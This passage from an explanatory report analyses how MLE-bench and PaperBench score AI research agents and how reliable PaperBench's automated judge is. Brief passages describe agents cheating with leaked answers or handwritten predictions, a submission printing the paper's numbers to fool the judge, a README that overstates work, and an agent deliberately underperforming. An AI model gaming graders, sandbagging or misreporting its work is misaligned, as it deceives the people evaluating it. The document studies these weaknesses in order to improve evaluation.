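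In practice, eight attempts are also less useful than pass@8 suggests. The measure counts a success if any of the submissions would have won a medal, but identifying that one requires the hidden test answers. A researcher without those answers has to choose using other data, and may choose badly. When Chan and colleagues let GPT-4o work for 100 hours, its medal rate sometimes fell because AIDE had replaced a better solution with a worse one, though it still ended higher, at 11.8%.

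### Medal rates in 2026

Medal rates have risen quickly. FM Agent reached 43.6% in October 2025, and the best systems of 2026 are well above that. Two of the results below come from Chan and colleagues' official leaderboard as of April 2026. The others come from *ScienceFlow* (2026), by a team at Huawei, and *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (2026), in which Li, Murtadha and colleagues tested their own system, Praxist, against Anthropic's Claude Code.

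| System | Any medal | Runs | Time limit per competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLEvolve, with Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3% | Average of repeated runs | 12 hours |
| ScienceFlow | 70.2% | Average of three | 24 hours |
| Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.3% | One | 24 hours (36 for five competitions) |
| Disarray, with four models | 77.8% | Average of repeated runs | 24 hours |
| Praxist, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.0% | One | 24 hours (36 for five competitions) |

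Praxist has the highest rate, but for each competition its developers reported the highest-scoring attempt under the official grader that also passed their integrity checks. They therefore used the hidden answers to choose among many attempts, much as pass@k does, so the rate isn't the chance that a single submission wins a medal. They advise against comparing their results with the official leaderboard.

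Praxist and Claude Code also had much more computing power than the standard setup provides. They ran on H100 GPUs, which are far faster than the A10, with up to eight experiments at once on each competition. Model use cost about $3,054 for Praxist and $38,370 for Claude Code.

Disarray's developers disclosed that it used leaked test answers. The leaderboard's maintainers list four competitions in which the data reveals the answers or makes a near-perfect score trivial. These are worth at most 5.3 percentage points in total, so they alone cannot explain Disarray's 16-point lead over MLEvolve, which had no reported leakage. The maintainers have put off fixing the flaws until a second version of the benchmark because changes would invalidate existing results.

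That leaves ScienceFlow's 70.2% as the best guide to what one 24-hour run can achieve. But that score is for a whole system, including its scaffold and hardware, and the same model might score very differently with another scaffold. The official leaderboard lists running times but not hardware, and the standard hardware is only a recommendation.

Some published results differ even more from those of a single attempt. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) counts the best medal recorded for each Lite competition during a development campaign in which grades were visible between rounds. The paper states that this is not a single-attempt success rate.

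### How fair is the comparison with people?

MLE-bench awards a medal when the agent's score on the benchmark's test set would have earned one on the Kaggle leaderboard, which was scored on a different test set. Chan and colleagues checked that sample submissions and gold-level submissions scored consistently with the human leaderboard, and they expect the scores to be comparable on average, though scores in individual competitions can fail to match. A competition on segmenting kidney images had only eight training examples, and MLE-bench moves three of them to the test set, leaving the agent five to learn from. In the competition on ancient scrolls, the new test set has only one example.

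Errors in preparing the data can make a competition easier or harder. In a speech recognition competition, the benchmark fails to keep the speakers in the test set separate from those in the training set. This probably makes the task easier, because a model may have already learned the voices. In a chemistry competition, the structures of the test molecules are missing from one of the files. Small changes in difficulty matter most where leaderboard scores are close together, and the maintainers list three competitions in which the top score is barely above the median.

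Agents' newer tools may also make older competitions easier. The insults competition predates modern language models, which may be why an agent built on a small language model won gold there in 17 of 18 attempts. Fang and colleagues call the human baselines outdated, and add that the benchmark's scripts do some of the agent's work by preparing the data. In the original tests, agents won medals in competitions from 2013 to 2022 but struggled with later ones. Human competitors had advantages too, since they often had weeks or months to work on their entries and could submit up to five times a day for a score on the public leaderboard.

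Winning solutions may also have been in a model's training data, since many are public. To test for this, Chan and colleagues measured GPT-4o's familiarity with each competition's page and most popular discussion posts, and found no correlation with its performance. They also rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to hide their origin, and GPT-4o's medal rate barely changed (8.4%, compared with 8.5%). This is good evidence that memorization did not inflate GPT-4o's results much, but we can't conclude much from it about models trained since.

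Agents aren't allowed to look up solutions or write predictions by hand, and enforcing these rules takes human judgment. Chan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to check the logs of medal-winning attempts. It flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's for handwritten predictions, but all of these were false positives. A plagiarism detector found no close copies of public code. More recent systems have needed closer checking. Praxist's developers discarded their previous best result on nine competitions because they judged the line of work behind it to be contaminated, and Claude Code received no score on five competitions after a screen for severe cheating.

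### What a medal says about reuse

The grader is easy to trust in one sense, because it always gives the same predictions file the same score and doesn't rely on a language model's judgment. But it does not check the code. If the agent in the earlier example had disconnected its penalty term, it would have lost no points here as long as the ordinary classifier predicted well.

A medal earned without cheating or leaks is evidence that the agent built a model that works on new data of the same kind, which can be valuable to someone with a similar dataset. But the score doesn't measure whether the model is small and fast enough to use or, as on RE-Bench, whether a person can follow the code.

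Pursuing a medal can even make code harder to reuse. In a separate test on predicting credit card defaults, FM Agent raised its score from 0.7951 to 0.7981 by increasing the number of input features from 1,097 to 1,734. Such a gain might decide a medal on a crowded leaderboard, but a researcher may prefer the simpler version. Similarly, a cactus detector that scores 0.99996 is probably as useful as a perfect one.

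At worst, a gold medal can go to a model with no practical use. The data on pizza requests includes a field for the giver's username, which shows whether the request succeeded. A model that uses this field can predict the test set perfectly, but it can't predict the outcome of a new request because nobody has given a pizza yet. Some of the original contestants may have found the same shortcut, which would explain why the gold threshold is so far above silver.

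The time the agent's code could save depends on the result the researcher needs. An engineer could write a sensible solution to a Low-complexity competition in under two hours, so the agent's code would save time only if reviewing and repairing it took less than that. The saving could be much larger if the researcher needs a medal-level result, because the human teams that reached that level often worked for weeks.

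## PaperBench and rubrics that split a replication into graded parts

PaperBench grades an agent's code as well as its results, whereas MLE-bench grades only the agent's predictions. In PaperBench, the agent must rebuild the experiments of a published machine learning paper from scratch. The benchmark's 20 papers were all Spotlight or Oral presentations at ICML 2024, a major machine learning conference.

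### The task

The agent receives the paper and an addendum in which the paper's authors clarify vague details and mark some parts as out of scope. It can browse the web but may not look at the authors' code or anyone else's replication. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden URLs and disqualified 10 of 646 runs. The agent never sees the rubric, so it has to work out from the paper what needs replicating.

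In PaperBench, the agent submits a folder of code with a script, reproduce.sh, that runs all the experiments. The graders copy this folder to a fresh machine with one A10 GPU and run the script there. Only results from this second run count, so an agent gets no credit for a results file it wrote beforehand. However, a program that prints numbers copied from the paper could still earn credit, because it would create new files during the rerun and the judge doesn't see the source code when it checks results.

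PaperBench's papers are easier to replicate than many others. Starace and colleagues excluded papers with too little detail to follow and papers that need several machines, closed models such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants. They then contacted 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help.

### How the rubric tree works

Each paper's rubric starts with a single broad requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions, and divides it into smaller and smaller ones. In the rubric for a paper on training an agent using encoded reward functions, one branch runs from the whole paper to its methods, then to the model's architecture, then to one of the model's networks. It ends at a leaf criterion that requires the code to sort rewards into 32 bins. Starace and colleagues kept dividing until an expert who knew the paper could check each leaf in under 15 minutes. The smallest rubric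 has 69 leaf criteria and the largest has 1,963.

The judge gives each leaf 1 if the attempt meets it and 0 if not. Every requirement above the leaves gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

parent's score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here s is the score of each requirement below the parent and w is its weight. The score at the top of the tree is the replication score, and the benchmark's main result is the average replication score over all 20 papers.

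Each requirement's weight reflects its importance relative to the others under the same parent, not its difficulty. A leaf's effect on the final score depends on its share of the weight at every level above it. If a branch has three quarters of the paper's weight and contains ten equal leaves, each leaf is worth 7.5 points out of 100. Splitting the same branch into 100 equal leaves would make each one worth 0.75 points, but the branch would still be worth 75.

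Two research engineers drafted each rubric. After internal review, one of the paper's authors checked it, often over several rounds. Each rubric took many tens of hours. An author's approval is good evidence that a rubric covers what matters in the paper, but the weights are still a matter of judgment. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be just as valid. An attempt's score could change with the version used, as it could with the choice of reference solution on RE-Bench.

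### Code, execution and results

Each leaf criterion is one of three types. The sample criteria below, from Starace and colleagues, concern a paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget after an update.

| Type | What the judge decides | Example | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | Does the source code appear to implement this correctly? | Code generates a model's predictions on a test set, grades them and builds two datasets from them | 3,674 (44%) |
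| Execution | Did running the script carry this out? | The script has evaluated one forecasting method in every setup the paper lists and recorded the F1 scores | 4,076 (49%) |
| Result Match | Do the outputs agree with the paper? | The F1 scores show that removing one term from the method makes it worse in every setup | 566 (7%) |

The Result Match example requires a replication to reproduce the paper's finding, but not its exact numbers. This is reasonable, since a correct replication will rarely give identical figures.

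The Code Development and Execution criteria give credit for partial progress, since most attempts would score close to zero on Result Match criteria alone. A rubric can't rely only on Code Development criteria, because nobody can reliably tell whether complex code is fully correct by reading it. If they could, those criteria would be enough in principle, since fully correct code would produce the right results when run.

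The disconnected penalty term in the earlier example shows why all three types of criteria are useful. A judge could miss the bug and mark the Code Development criterion as met, and the training runs to the end, which satisfies the Execution criterion. But the classifier is no more robust than an ordinary one, so the replication should fail a criterion that checks for the paper's improvement.

The mix of leaves varies a lot between papers. One paper, on neural networks that solve physics equations, accounts for 1,815 of the 4,076 Execution leaves. Without that paper, 56% of the leaves would be about code and 36% about execution.

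### A small tree worked by hand

Suppose a paper has two results, a main result with a weight of 3 and an ablation with a weight of 1. An ablation is an experiment that removes part of the method to see how much that part contributed. Each result has three equally weighted leaves, one of each type.

If an agent writes correct code for both experiments but never runs it, it meets one leaf in three for each result. Both branches then score 1/3, and the replication score is (3 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3) / 4, or 33%. PaperBench Code-Dev, the code-only variant, drops the other leaves, so the same attempt scores 100%.

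A second agent skips the ablation and replicates the main result completely. It scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4, or 75%, on both versions. The first agent ranks higher on the code-only variant, although it has produced no results.

The 33% also depends on the weights. If each Code Development leaf counted twice as much as each of the others, the first agent would score 50%. The real rubrics seem to be close to this. In one set of tests, OpenAI's o1 met 43.3% of the Code Development criteria by weight, 4.5% of the Execution criteria and none of the Result Match criteria. Its overall score was 24.4%, which implies that code carries a little over half the weight on average. An agent could therefore score above 50% without running any experiments.

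### The first results

In the main 2025 tests, each model had up to 12 hours per paper and used a simple scaffold called BasicAgent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 21.0%, o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6.0% or less. Most of the models often stopped early, treating the work as finished or a problem as unsolvable.

Starace and colleagues then tried a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, which makes the model use all of its allotted time and asks it to work one step at a time. This raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 16.1%. As on MLE-bench, the score depends on both the model and its scaffold.

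Breaking the scores down by type shows where the credit came from:

| Attempt | Overall | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 26.0% | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Best human attempts (three papers) | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

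The agents earned almost all of their credit for code. Their scripts could run for up to 12 hours on the fresh machine but took an average of 5.5 minutes, far too short for most of the papers' experiments. When given three times as long to work, o1 improved slightly on execution and results but not on code.

Scores also varied widely between runs of the same agent. On one paper, o3-mini with IterativeAgent scored 14%, 54% and 68% in its three attempts. A single run on a single paper is therefore weak evidence about an agent's ability.

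The human figures come from eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. Four papers were each attempted by three of them. They worked part-time on the papers they felt most confident about and could use AI assistants. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. The average of 41.4% after 48 hours covers three papers because the attempt at the fourth ended at 24 hours. The 48 hours include time when experiments ran unattended.

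This comparison favors the humans because their score of 41.4% after 48 hours is the best of three attempts, while o1's 26.6% on the same papers is an average of three. A typical participant may have scored closer to o1. But o1 made most of its progress in the first hour and then leveled off, while the humans started slowly and moved ahead after about 24 hours. Even the best human attempts met less than 10% of the Result Match criteria by weight, so more time might have raised the human score considerably.

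### Why the code-only variant is so popular, and so easy to misread

In 2025, running o1 on the full PaperBench cost about $400 per paper, and grading cost another $66. The Code-Dev version needs no GPU and cuts the grading cost to about $10. Starace and colleagues offered it as a rough first indication of how an agent would do on the full benchmark.

It's a very rough one. For o1, the correlation between the two scores was 0.48, so the code-only score accounts for just 23% of the variation in the full score. Starace and colleagues fitted this line:

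full score = 0.45 × code-only score + 0.05

Even a perfect code-only score would give a predicted full score of only 50%.

In August 2026, Qwen reported a score of 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.5% and Claude Fable 5 at 88.8%. Qwen labels the benchmark "PaperBench" in its results table and explains only in a footnote that these are Code-Dev scores, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The fitted line predicts a full PaperBench score of 47% for a Code-Dev score of 93.0%, but the line describes o1, which averaged 43.4% on Code-Dev, and there is no good reason to expect it to hold for a much stronger model.

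The 93.0% is still impressive. Qwen3.8-Max wrote code that the judge accepted for nearly everything in the rubrics, which no model came close to doing in 2025.

Comparing a Code-Dev score with a score on the full benchmark can make progress look larger than it is. *ReproAgent* (2026) reports a Code-Dev score of 73.7% for its system and compares it with 19.8% for BasicAgent, a gain of 53.9 points. But the BasicAgent figures match Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the full benchmark. On Code Development criteria alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.4%, which would reduce the gain to about 38 points. Part of the remaining gain probably comes from ReproAgent's newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

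Comparisons with people can go wrong in the same way. *DeepCode* (2025) reports that its system scored 75.9% on the three papers with human scores, against 72.4% for the best human attempts, and concludes that the system surpasses experts. The 72.4% covers only the participants' code, but they also had to run their experiments and match the results, so they had less time to write code than someone working only toward the Code Development criteria. The 3.5-point lead is also smaller than the reported margin of 4.5 points on DeepCode's own score.

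### Full-benchmark scores in 2026

Scores on the full benchmark are much lower. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on all 20 papers, with 24 hours per paper and GPT-5.4 as the judge. Its own system, AiScientist, divides the work among specialized agents that keep their plans, logs and results in shared files. Seven months later, *CLEAR* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reported a cheaper system that turns the target paper into a detailed specification before any model writes code.

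| System | Replication score | Average cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| BasicAgent, with GLM-5 | 22.6% | $4.90 |
| IterativeAgent, with GLM-5 | 22.4% | $54.90 |
| Codex, with GPT-5.5 | 29.5% | $33.05 |
| CLEAR | 29.9% | $7.91 |
| AiScientist, with Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5% | $15.67 |
| AiScientist, with GLM-5 | 33.7% | $12.20 |

With the same model, GLM-5, AiScientist scored 11 points more than either of PaperBench's own scaffolds, BasicAgent and IterativeAgent. IterativeAgent, which makes the model work longer, cost 11 times as much as BasicAgent and didn't improve the score. Part of AiScientist's advantage comes from its shared files. When Chen and colleagues removed them, the score fell by 6.4 points.

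GLM-5 scored only slightly higher with BasicAgent than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in 2025. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the judge had changed from o3-mini to GPT-5.4, and a stricter judge could hide a large improvement in the models. Comparing AiScientist's 33.7% with the human score of 41.4% is risky for the same reason, and also because the human score covers only three of the papers.

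Scores of about 30% on the full benchmark are hard to reconcile with scores of about 90% on Code-Dev. If code carries a little over half the weight, an agent that met 90% of the code criteria would score more than 45% overall without running anything. The two sets of tests share no models, and the Code-Dev results include newer ones. The judges also differ, and in the full test an agent must divide its time between writing code and running it. Testing the same model on both versions with the same judge would help separate these explanations.

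OpenAI uses a ten-paper version of PaperBench for safety testing. It contains only papers that need less than 10 GB of external data, and the agent can't browse the web, so scores on this version aren't comparable with those on the full benchmark or Code-Dev.

### What a researcher could reuse from a 40% replication

Suppose a paper has five equally important results, each with one leaf of each type, and all 15 leaves have equal weight. Any attempt that meets six of them scores 40%. These three attempts all do:

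| Attempt | Code leaves | Execution leaves | Result leaves | Replication score | Code-Dev score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two finished experiments | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 40% |
| All code written, one experiment run | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 40% | 100% |
| Three experiments run, none matching | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 40% | 60% |

The two finished experiments are the safest to build on. A researcher still has to review them, but they run on a clean machine and their results match the paper's. Their data loading and training code may also be useful for the three missing experiments.

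The attempt with all the code is riskier. If the judge graded the code correctly, the researcher may only need to run it and wait. But nobody has run four of the five experiments, and the fifth gave the wrong result. The cause might be a wrong setting or a mistake in code that all five experiments share.

When three experiments run but none match the paper's results, the researcher has to find out why. The agent may have trained for too short a time or filled in a missing detail differently from the authors, or the original result may not hold up. The disconnected penalty term would also produce this pattern.

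The best human attempts scored 72.4% for code, 20.4% for execution and 8.9% for results, so they most resemble the attempt with all the code. An agent with the same overall score could have very different scores on these three parts.

An average also hides how much scores vary from paper to paper. AiScientist with GLM-5 averaged 33.7%, but it scored 61% on one paper and 8% on another. Codex had a lower average but did better on six of the 20 papers, including one where it scored 32% and AiScientist scored 15%. A researcher interested in one type of problem could reasonably prefer the system with the lower average.

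*PRBench* (2026), a benchmark about reproducing physics papers, addresses part of this problem. Alongside its weighted average, it reports the share of tasks on which an agent scores above 0.9 on every grading dimension. None of the three attempts in the example would count as a success under such a rule.

A good but limited defense of PaperBench is that the replication score is only a summary, and the tree shows where the credit came from. The judge records a decision and a short explanation for every leaf, so a researcher with the graded tree could tell the three attempts apart in a few minutes. A medal or a normalized score gives no such breakdown. The table of 2025 results by type already shows more about what the agents could do than their overall scores do.

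The graded tree is a limited guide to repair. Starace and colleagues placed later requirements after the ones they build on, but didn't specify which earlier requirements each one needs. They suggest adding these links in future. Without them, a faulty data loader might fail one leaf and make ten experiments worthless, while the tree would show a single failure next to ten pieces of apparently correct code. The weights reflect importance, so they also don't indicate how long the missing parts would take.

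The score also penalizes some useful work. Starace and colleagues note that the original authors' code is often incomplete or buggy, and that it lacks the reproduce.sh script, without which a submission scores zero on every Execution and Result Match criterion. The original code could therefore score below an agent's replication, even though most researchers would rather start from the original.

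A new paper won't have a rubric, so a researcher would need someone to write one first. Each rubric in PaperBench took many tens of hours to write, and Starace and colleagues found that models such as o1 couldn't reliably write one on their own. For some papers, writing the rubric would take longer than checking the agent's code directly.

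## How accurate PaperBench's automated judge is

A PaperBench score combines hundreds of verdicts on leaf criteria. A language model makes all of these verdicts, because human experts would need tens of hours to grade each attempt. Starace and colleagues use a figure of 12 hours per attempt to compare costs. Even at that rate, grading their 646 attempts would have taken one person nearly four years of full-time work and cost about $1,200 per attempt. Their automated judge, SimpleJudge, costs about $66 per attempt when it runs on OpenAI's o3-mini model.

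### How SimpleJudge grades a leaf

SimpleJudge grades each leaf separately, so an average rubric needs about 416 gradings. Each one has five steps:

1. A filter selects the types of file that matter for the leaf. For Code Development and Execution leaves, it keeps source code, documentation and configuration files. For Result Match leaves, it keeps documentation and any text files likely to contain tables of results, provided they are newer than the start of the rerun.
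2. If these files fit in the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once) with 10,000 tokens to spare, the model gets all of them. Otherwise it ranks them by relevance to the criterion and gets the top ten, or fewer if ten don't fit.
3. The model also gets the paper, the authors' clarifications, the criterion and some of the criteria that come before it in the rubric.
4. The model describes what would meet the criterion, compares the files with that description, and gives a score of 1 or 0 with its reasons.
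5. A second model, GPT-4o, extracts the score and a short explanation from the answer.

The evidence depends on the type of leaf:

| Evidence | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| README and other documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source code | Yes | Yes | No |
| reproduce.sh | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log of the rerun | No | Yes | Yes |
| Files the rerun produced | No | No | Yes |

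This procedure can mark correct work as failed. The model ranks files using only their names and folders, so it may leave out a file called misc2.py that contains an important function. Under the grading prompt, the model must then assume it has all the files and treat anything missing as a failure. A large, badly organized submission could therefore lose credit for code that works. A result saved only as a plot image could also fail, because the filter keeps only text files.

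### Testing the judge against human experts

To measure the judge's accuracy, Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval, a set of partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from its development set. Some replications start from scratch and others modify the original authors' code. Human experts graded every leaf, and the researchers used those grades to score SimpleJudge running on five models.

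| Judge | Cost per paper | F1 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | $0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as the judge for their main results because it scored almost as well as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. Judging is expensive with any model because the judge rereads the paper and the submission's files for each leaf, which comes to about 50 million input tokens per paper.

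These figures are averages across papers, so F1 can't be calculated exactly from the precision and recall shown beside it. For example, GPT-4o-mini's F1 is lower than both its precision and its recall.

The judge's accuracy also depends on what it is grading. The next table gives F1 for each type of leaf:

| Judge | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
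| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| o1 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

On Result Match leaves, o3-mini closes 89% of the gap between a random judge's F1 and a perfect one, but it closes only about half the gap on Code Development leaves, where its F1 is 0.72. Starace and colleagues consider 0.72 acceptable for tracking progress on code, but agents earn most of their credit on Code Development leaves. That F1 is also the relevant one for scores on the code-only variant, where the better-known overall F1 of 0.83 makes the judge look more reliable than it is.

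Code is hard to judge partly because the papers leave out details. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared 8,921 PaperBench requirements with the text of the papers and found that the papers fully specify only 45.4% of all requirements and 37.3% of code requirements. When a paper doesn't give a learning rate, for example, a judge has to decide whether the agent's choice is reasonable. Clarifications from the papers' authors fill some of these gaps.

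### What leaf errors do to the total score

Let s be the true score, the weighted share of leaves that an attempt really meets. Suppose the judge passes a share t of the met leaves and a share f of the unmet ones. On average, the reported score is then:

reported score = s × t + (1 − s) × f

A perfect judge marks every met leaf of the rubric as met (t = 1) and no unmet leaf as met (f = 0). Starace and colleagues don't report t and f separately. If, for example, the judge were right 83% of the time on both met and unmet leaves, t would be 0.83 and f would be 0.17. An attempt with a true score of 20% would then be reported as 30%, and one with a true score of 90% as 76%.

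The judge's errors raise low scores and lower high ones. If an attempt meets 80 of 400 equally weighted rubric leaves, the judge wrongly fails about 14 of those 80 and wrongly passes about 54 of the other 320, which raises the score by about 40 leaves, or 10 percentage points. The two kinds of error cancel out only when the true score is 50%. At a true score of 90%, the judge wrongly fails more leaves than it wrongly passes, so the score falls.

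The formula can also be written as f + s × (t − f), so the judge shrinks differences between agents' scores. With the illustrative rates, it reports a true gap of 10 points as 6.6. The ranking stays correct on average if t and f are the same for every agent, but scores from different judges can't be compared directly. Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmark code that includes a version of PaperBench, therefore tells users to grade all the agents they compare with the same judge model.

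Real judges can be much better at recognizing good work than at catching mistakes. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents on office work, compared 1,622 of its judge's verdicts with those of human reviewers. The judge and the reviewers agreed on 92.9%. The judge failed only 3.3% of the checks that the reviewers passed, but it passed 29.5% of those they failed. These rates give t = 0.967 and f = 0.295 in the formula.

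| True score | Reported with t = 0.83, f = 0.17 | Reported with t = 0.967, f = 0.295 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 30% |
| 20% | 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 76% | 90% |
| 100% | 83% | 97% |

A judge with error rates like those in CoworkerBench would score strong attempts almost correctly but more than double the score of an attempt that deserves 20%. The 92.9% agreement between CoworkerBench's judge and the reviewers doesn't show this problem because the reviewers passed most of the checks.

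### Which errors cancel out

The formula gives an average, and the score of any one attempt will vary around it. If the judge's errors are independent and all leaves have equal weight, the standard error with n leaves is:

standard error = √(0.83 × 0.17 / n)

For 400 leaves the standard error is 1.9 points, so the 20% attempt would usually be reported as between 28% and 32%. The random part of the error nearly cancels out, and an average over 20 such papers would have a standard error of 0.4 points. PaperBench's smallest rubric, with 69 leaves, has a standard error of 4.5 points.

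The real scatter is probably larger. If 20 of the 400 leaves carry half the weight, the standard error rises to 4.3 points. Errors also tend to come in groups, because a judge that overlooks one file can fail every leaf that depends on it. If the leaves fall into groups of ten that the judge grades either all correctly or all incorrectly, the 400 leaves count as only 40 independent ones and the standard error is 5.9 points.

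A judge that consistently passes too much or too little will still do so on a rubric of 4,000 leaves, and grading the same attempt several times will mostly repeat the same mistakes. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) found a stable difference between two judges that graded 30 papers written by AI agents. When they graded a paper again, each gave the same verdict at least 93% of the time. Yet on one part of the rubric, one judge passed 12 papers and the other passed six. The more lenient judge passed seven papers that the stricter one failed, and failed only one that the stricter one passed. Similarly, on ARE-bench, one judge passed 648 criteria that another failed, and failed 67 that the other passed.

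### Error rates vary between submissions

PaperBench's results show that the judge's error rates vary between submissions. If it always passed 17% of unmet leaves, no agent could average less than 17%. But with o3-mini as the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged only 5.0% on Code Development leaves, so the judge must have wrongly passed very few leaves in those attempts.

High scores also suggest that the judge can pass more than about 72% of met code leaves, the share that its F1 of 0.72 on code might imply. *DeepCode*, which also used the o3-mini judge, reports a code-only score of 84.8% for its system on a subset of five papers. On those submissions the judge must have passed at least 84.8% of the met leaves, unless it passed unmet leaves even more often.

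Very weak and very strong submissions may be easy for PaperBench's automated judge to grade; a weak submission that is a nearly empty folder, for example, contains little to misjudge. If so, the judge's errors matter most for submissions of middling quality.

It's also possible that the general impression a submission makes affects the judge's verdict on each leaf. Suppose the judge passes 95% of met leaves and 50% of unmet ones in a polished submission, but only 70% and 5% in a rough one. A polished attempt with a true score of 70% would get about 82%, and a rough one with a true score of 40% would get 31%. The judge would then widen the gap between them from 30 points to about 50. Human grades for submissions from a range of agents would show which explanation is right, if the judge's pass rates for met and unmet leaves were reported separately for each agent.

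### Using the verdicts to repair code

A researcher who wants to reuse an agent's code depends on the individual verdicts. With the illustrative rates and 400 equally weighted leaves, the verdicts would look like this:

| True score | Correct passes | False passes | Correct fails | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66 | 54 | 266 | 14 |
| 50% | 166 | 34 | 166 | 34 |
| 90% | 299 | 7 | 33 | 61 |

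At a true score of 50%, the reported total is exactly right even though 68 verdicts are wrong.

In the weaker, 20% attempt, nearly half of the leaves that the judge passes are really unmet, so a researcher who kept only the parts it passed would still inherit many faults. In the stronger, 90% attempt, about two thirds of the failures that the judge reports are false alarms, which take time to check. The judge also misses seven real faults in that attempt, one of which could be as serious as the disconnected penalty term in the earlier example.

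The judge's written explanations could help a researcher dismiss false alarms faster, for instance when the judge fails a leaf over a missing function that the researcher can see in the code. They help less with false passes, since a researcher has little reason to check a leaf that passed.

### What JudgeEval leaves uncertain

Five papers are a small sample. The leaves within a paper share the same code and subject, so hundreds of them are much weaker evidence than hundreds of unrelated leaves would be. A difference of one or two points between judges, such as the one between o1 and o3-mini, could easily be noise. Starace and colleagues also don't say that agents wrote the JudgeEval replications. If agents make different kinds of mistakes, such as writing code that looks right but has no effect, the judge could do worse on real submissions.

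The expert grades used as the answer key may contain errors too. Starace and colleagues don't report how many experts graded each replication or how often they agreed. *Idea2Plan* (2025) ran a similar test of judges that grade AI-written research plans, and had two people grade each of 30 plans. They agreed on 88.4% of the rubric questions (a kappa of 0.768), and a third person settled the rest. If experts disagree about as often on PaperBench, some of the judge's apparent errors are grades that another expert would have given. The best judge of the plans, GPT-5, had an F1 of 0.937, but every model tested made more false passes than false fails.

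Starace and colleagues note that SimpleJudge can also give different verdicts on the same submission. Grading a few submissions several times would show how much its verdicts vary, but not whether it is consistently too lenient or too harsh.

JudgeEval doesn't test submissions written to impress the judge. PaperBench asks agents to include a README describing what they achieved and how their code relates to the paper, and the judge gets the documentation for every type of leaf. An accurate README helps the judge find the right code, but one that overstates the work could cause false passes throughout the rubric, and those errors would not cancel out. Starace and colleagues call for tests with adversarial submissions and say they can't rule out loopholes. They also say an agent might deliberately do badly, which would matter most for safety decisions.

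### Judges since 2025

Some later work, including DeepCode, kept the original judge, o3-mini. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) also used it, to grade a smaller set of code-only tasks. Using the same judge makes scores easier to compare with the 2025 results, but it also keeps that judge's weakness on code.

Others have switched to newer judge models, including GPT-5.4 for the AiScientist results and Claude Opus 4.6 for Qwen's. Newer models are probably more accurate, but JudgeEval's published results don't cover either of these. A reported score of 93.0%, like Qwen's, requires a judge that passes nearly all met leaves, but that judge could be either very accurate or lenient. If it passes 97% of met leaves, the true score would be 95% if it also passes 17% of unmet leaves, but 89% if it passes 60% of them.

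Small score differences between models are especially hard to interpret. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored one percentage point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its ten-paper version of PaperBench. The part of the system card that reports this result does not name the judge or give its error rate. With the illustrative rates and 400 equally weighted leaves per paper, independent judge errors alone would give the difference between two models' scores a standard error of about 0.8 points. Variation between an agent's runs would add to that. OpenAI reasonably described the two models as similar in capability.

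Starace and colleagues tried a cheaper form of grading in which the judge scores whole branches of the rubric between 0 and 1. On one JudgeEval submission, this cut the cost to about a tenth and barely changed the total score. They also saw cases where it worked badly. A similar total also doesn't show that the judge scored each branch correctly.

*RECLAIM* (2026), a later benchmark on reproducing machine learning papers, replaces leaf-by-leaf verdicts with an auditor. The auditor is a model that uses tools to inspect a run and scores each claim on a scale with several bands. A printed number with no trace of the run that produced it scores 0 or 1, the bottom of the scale. This guards against an agent that simply prints the paper's results, which SimpleJudge could miss. But the auditor still depends on clear instructions. *RECLAIM* reports that two parts of its rubric conflict, so whether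 such a number gets 0 or 1 depends on which part the auditor applies.

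## Later tests of language models as rubric graders

JudgeEval measured how well five models could grade replications of five papers. Later experiments cover newer judges and far more tasks, but most of the graded work is research reports and ordinary software projects, so the results apply only indirectly to machine learning research.

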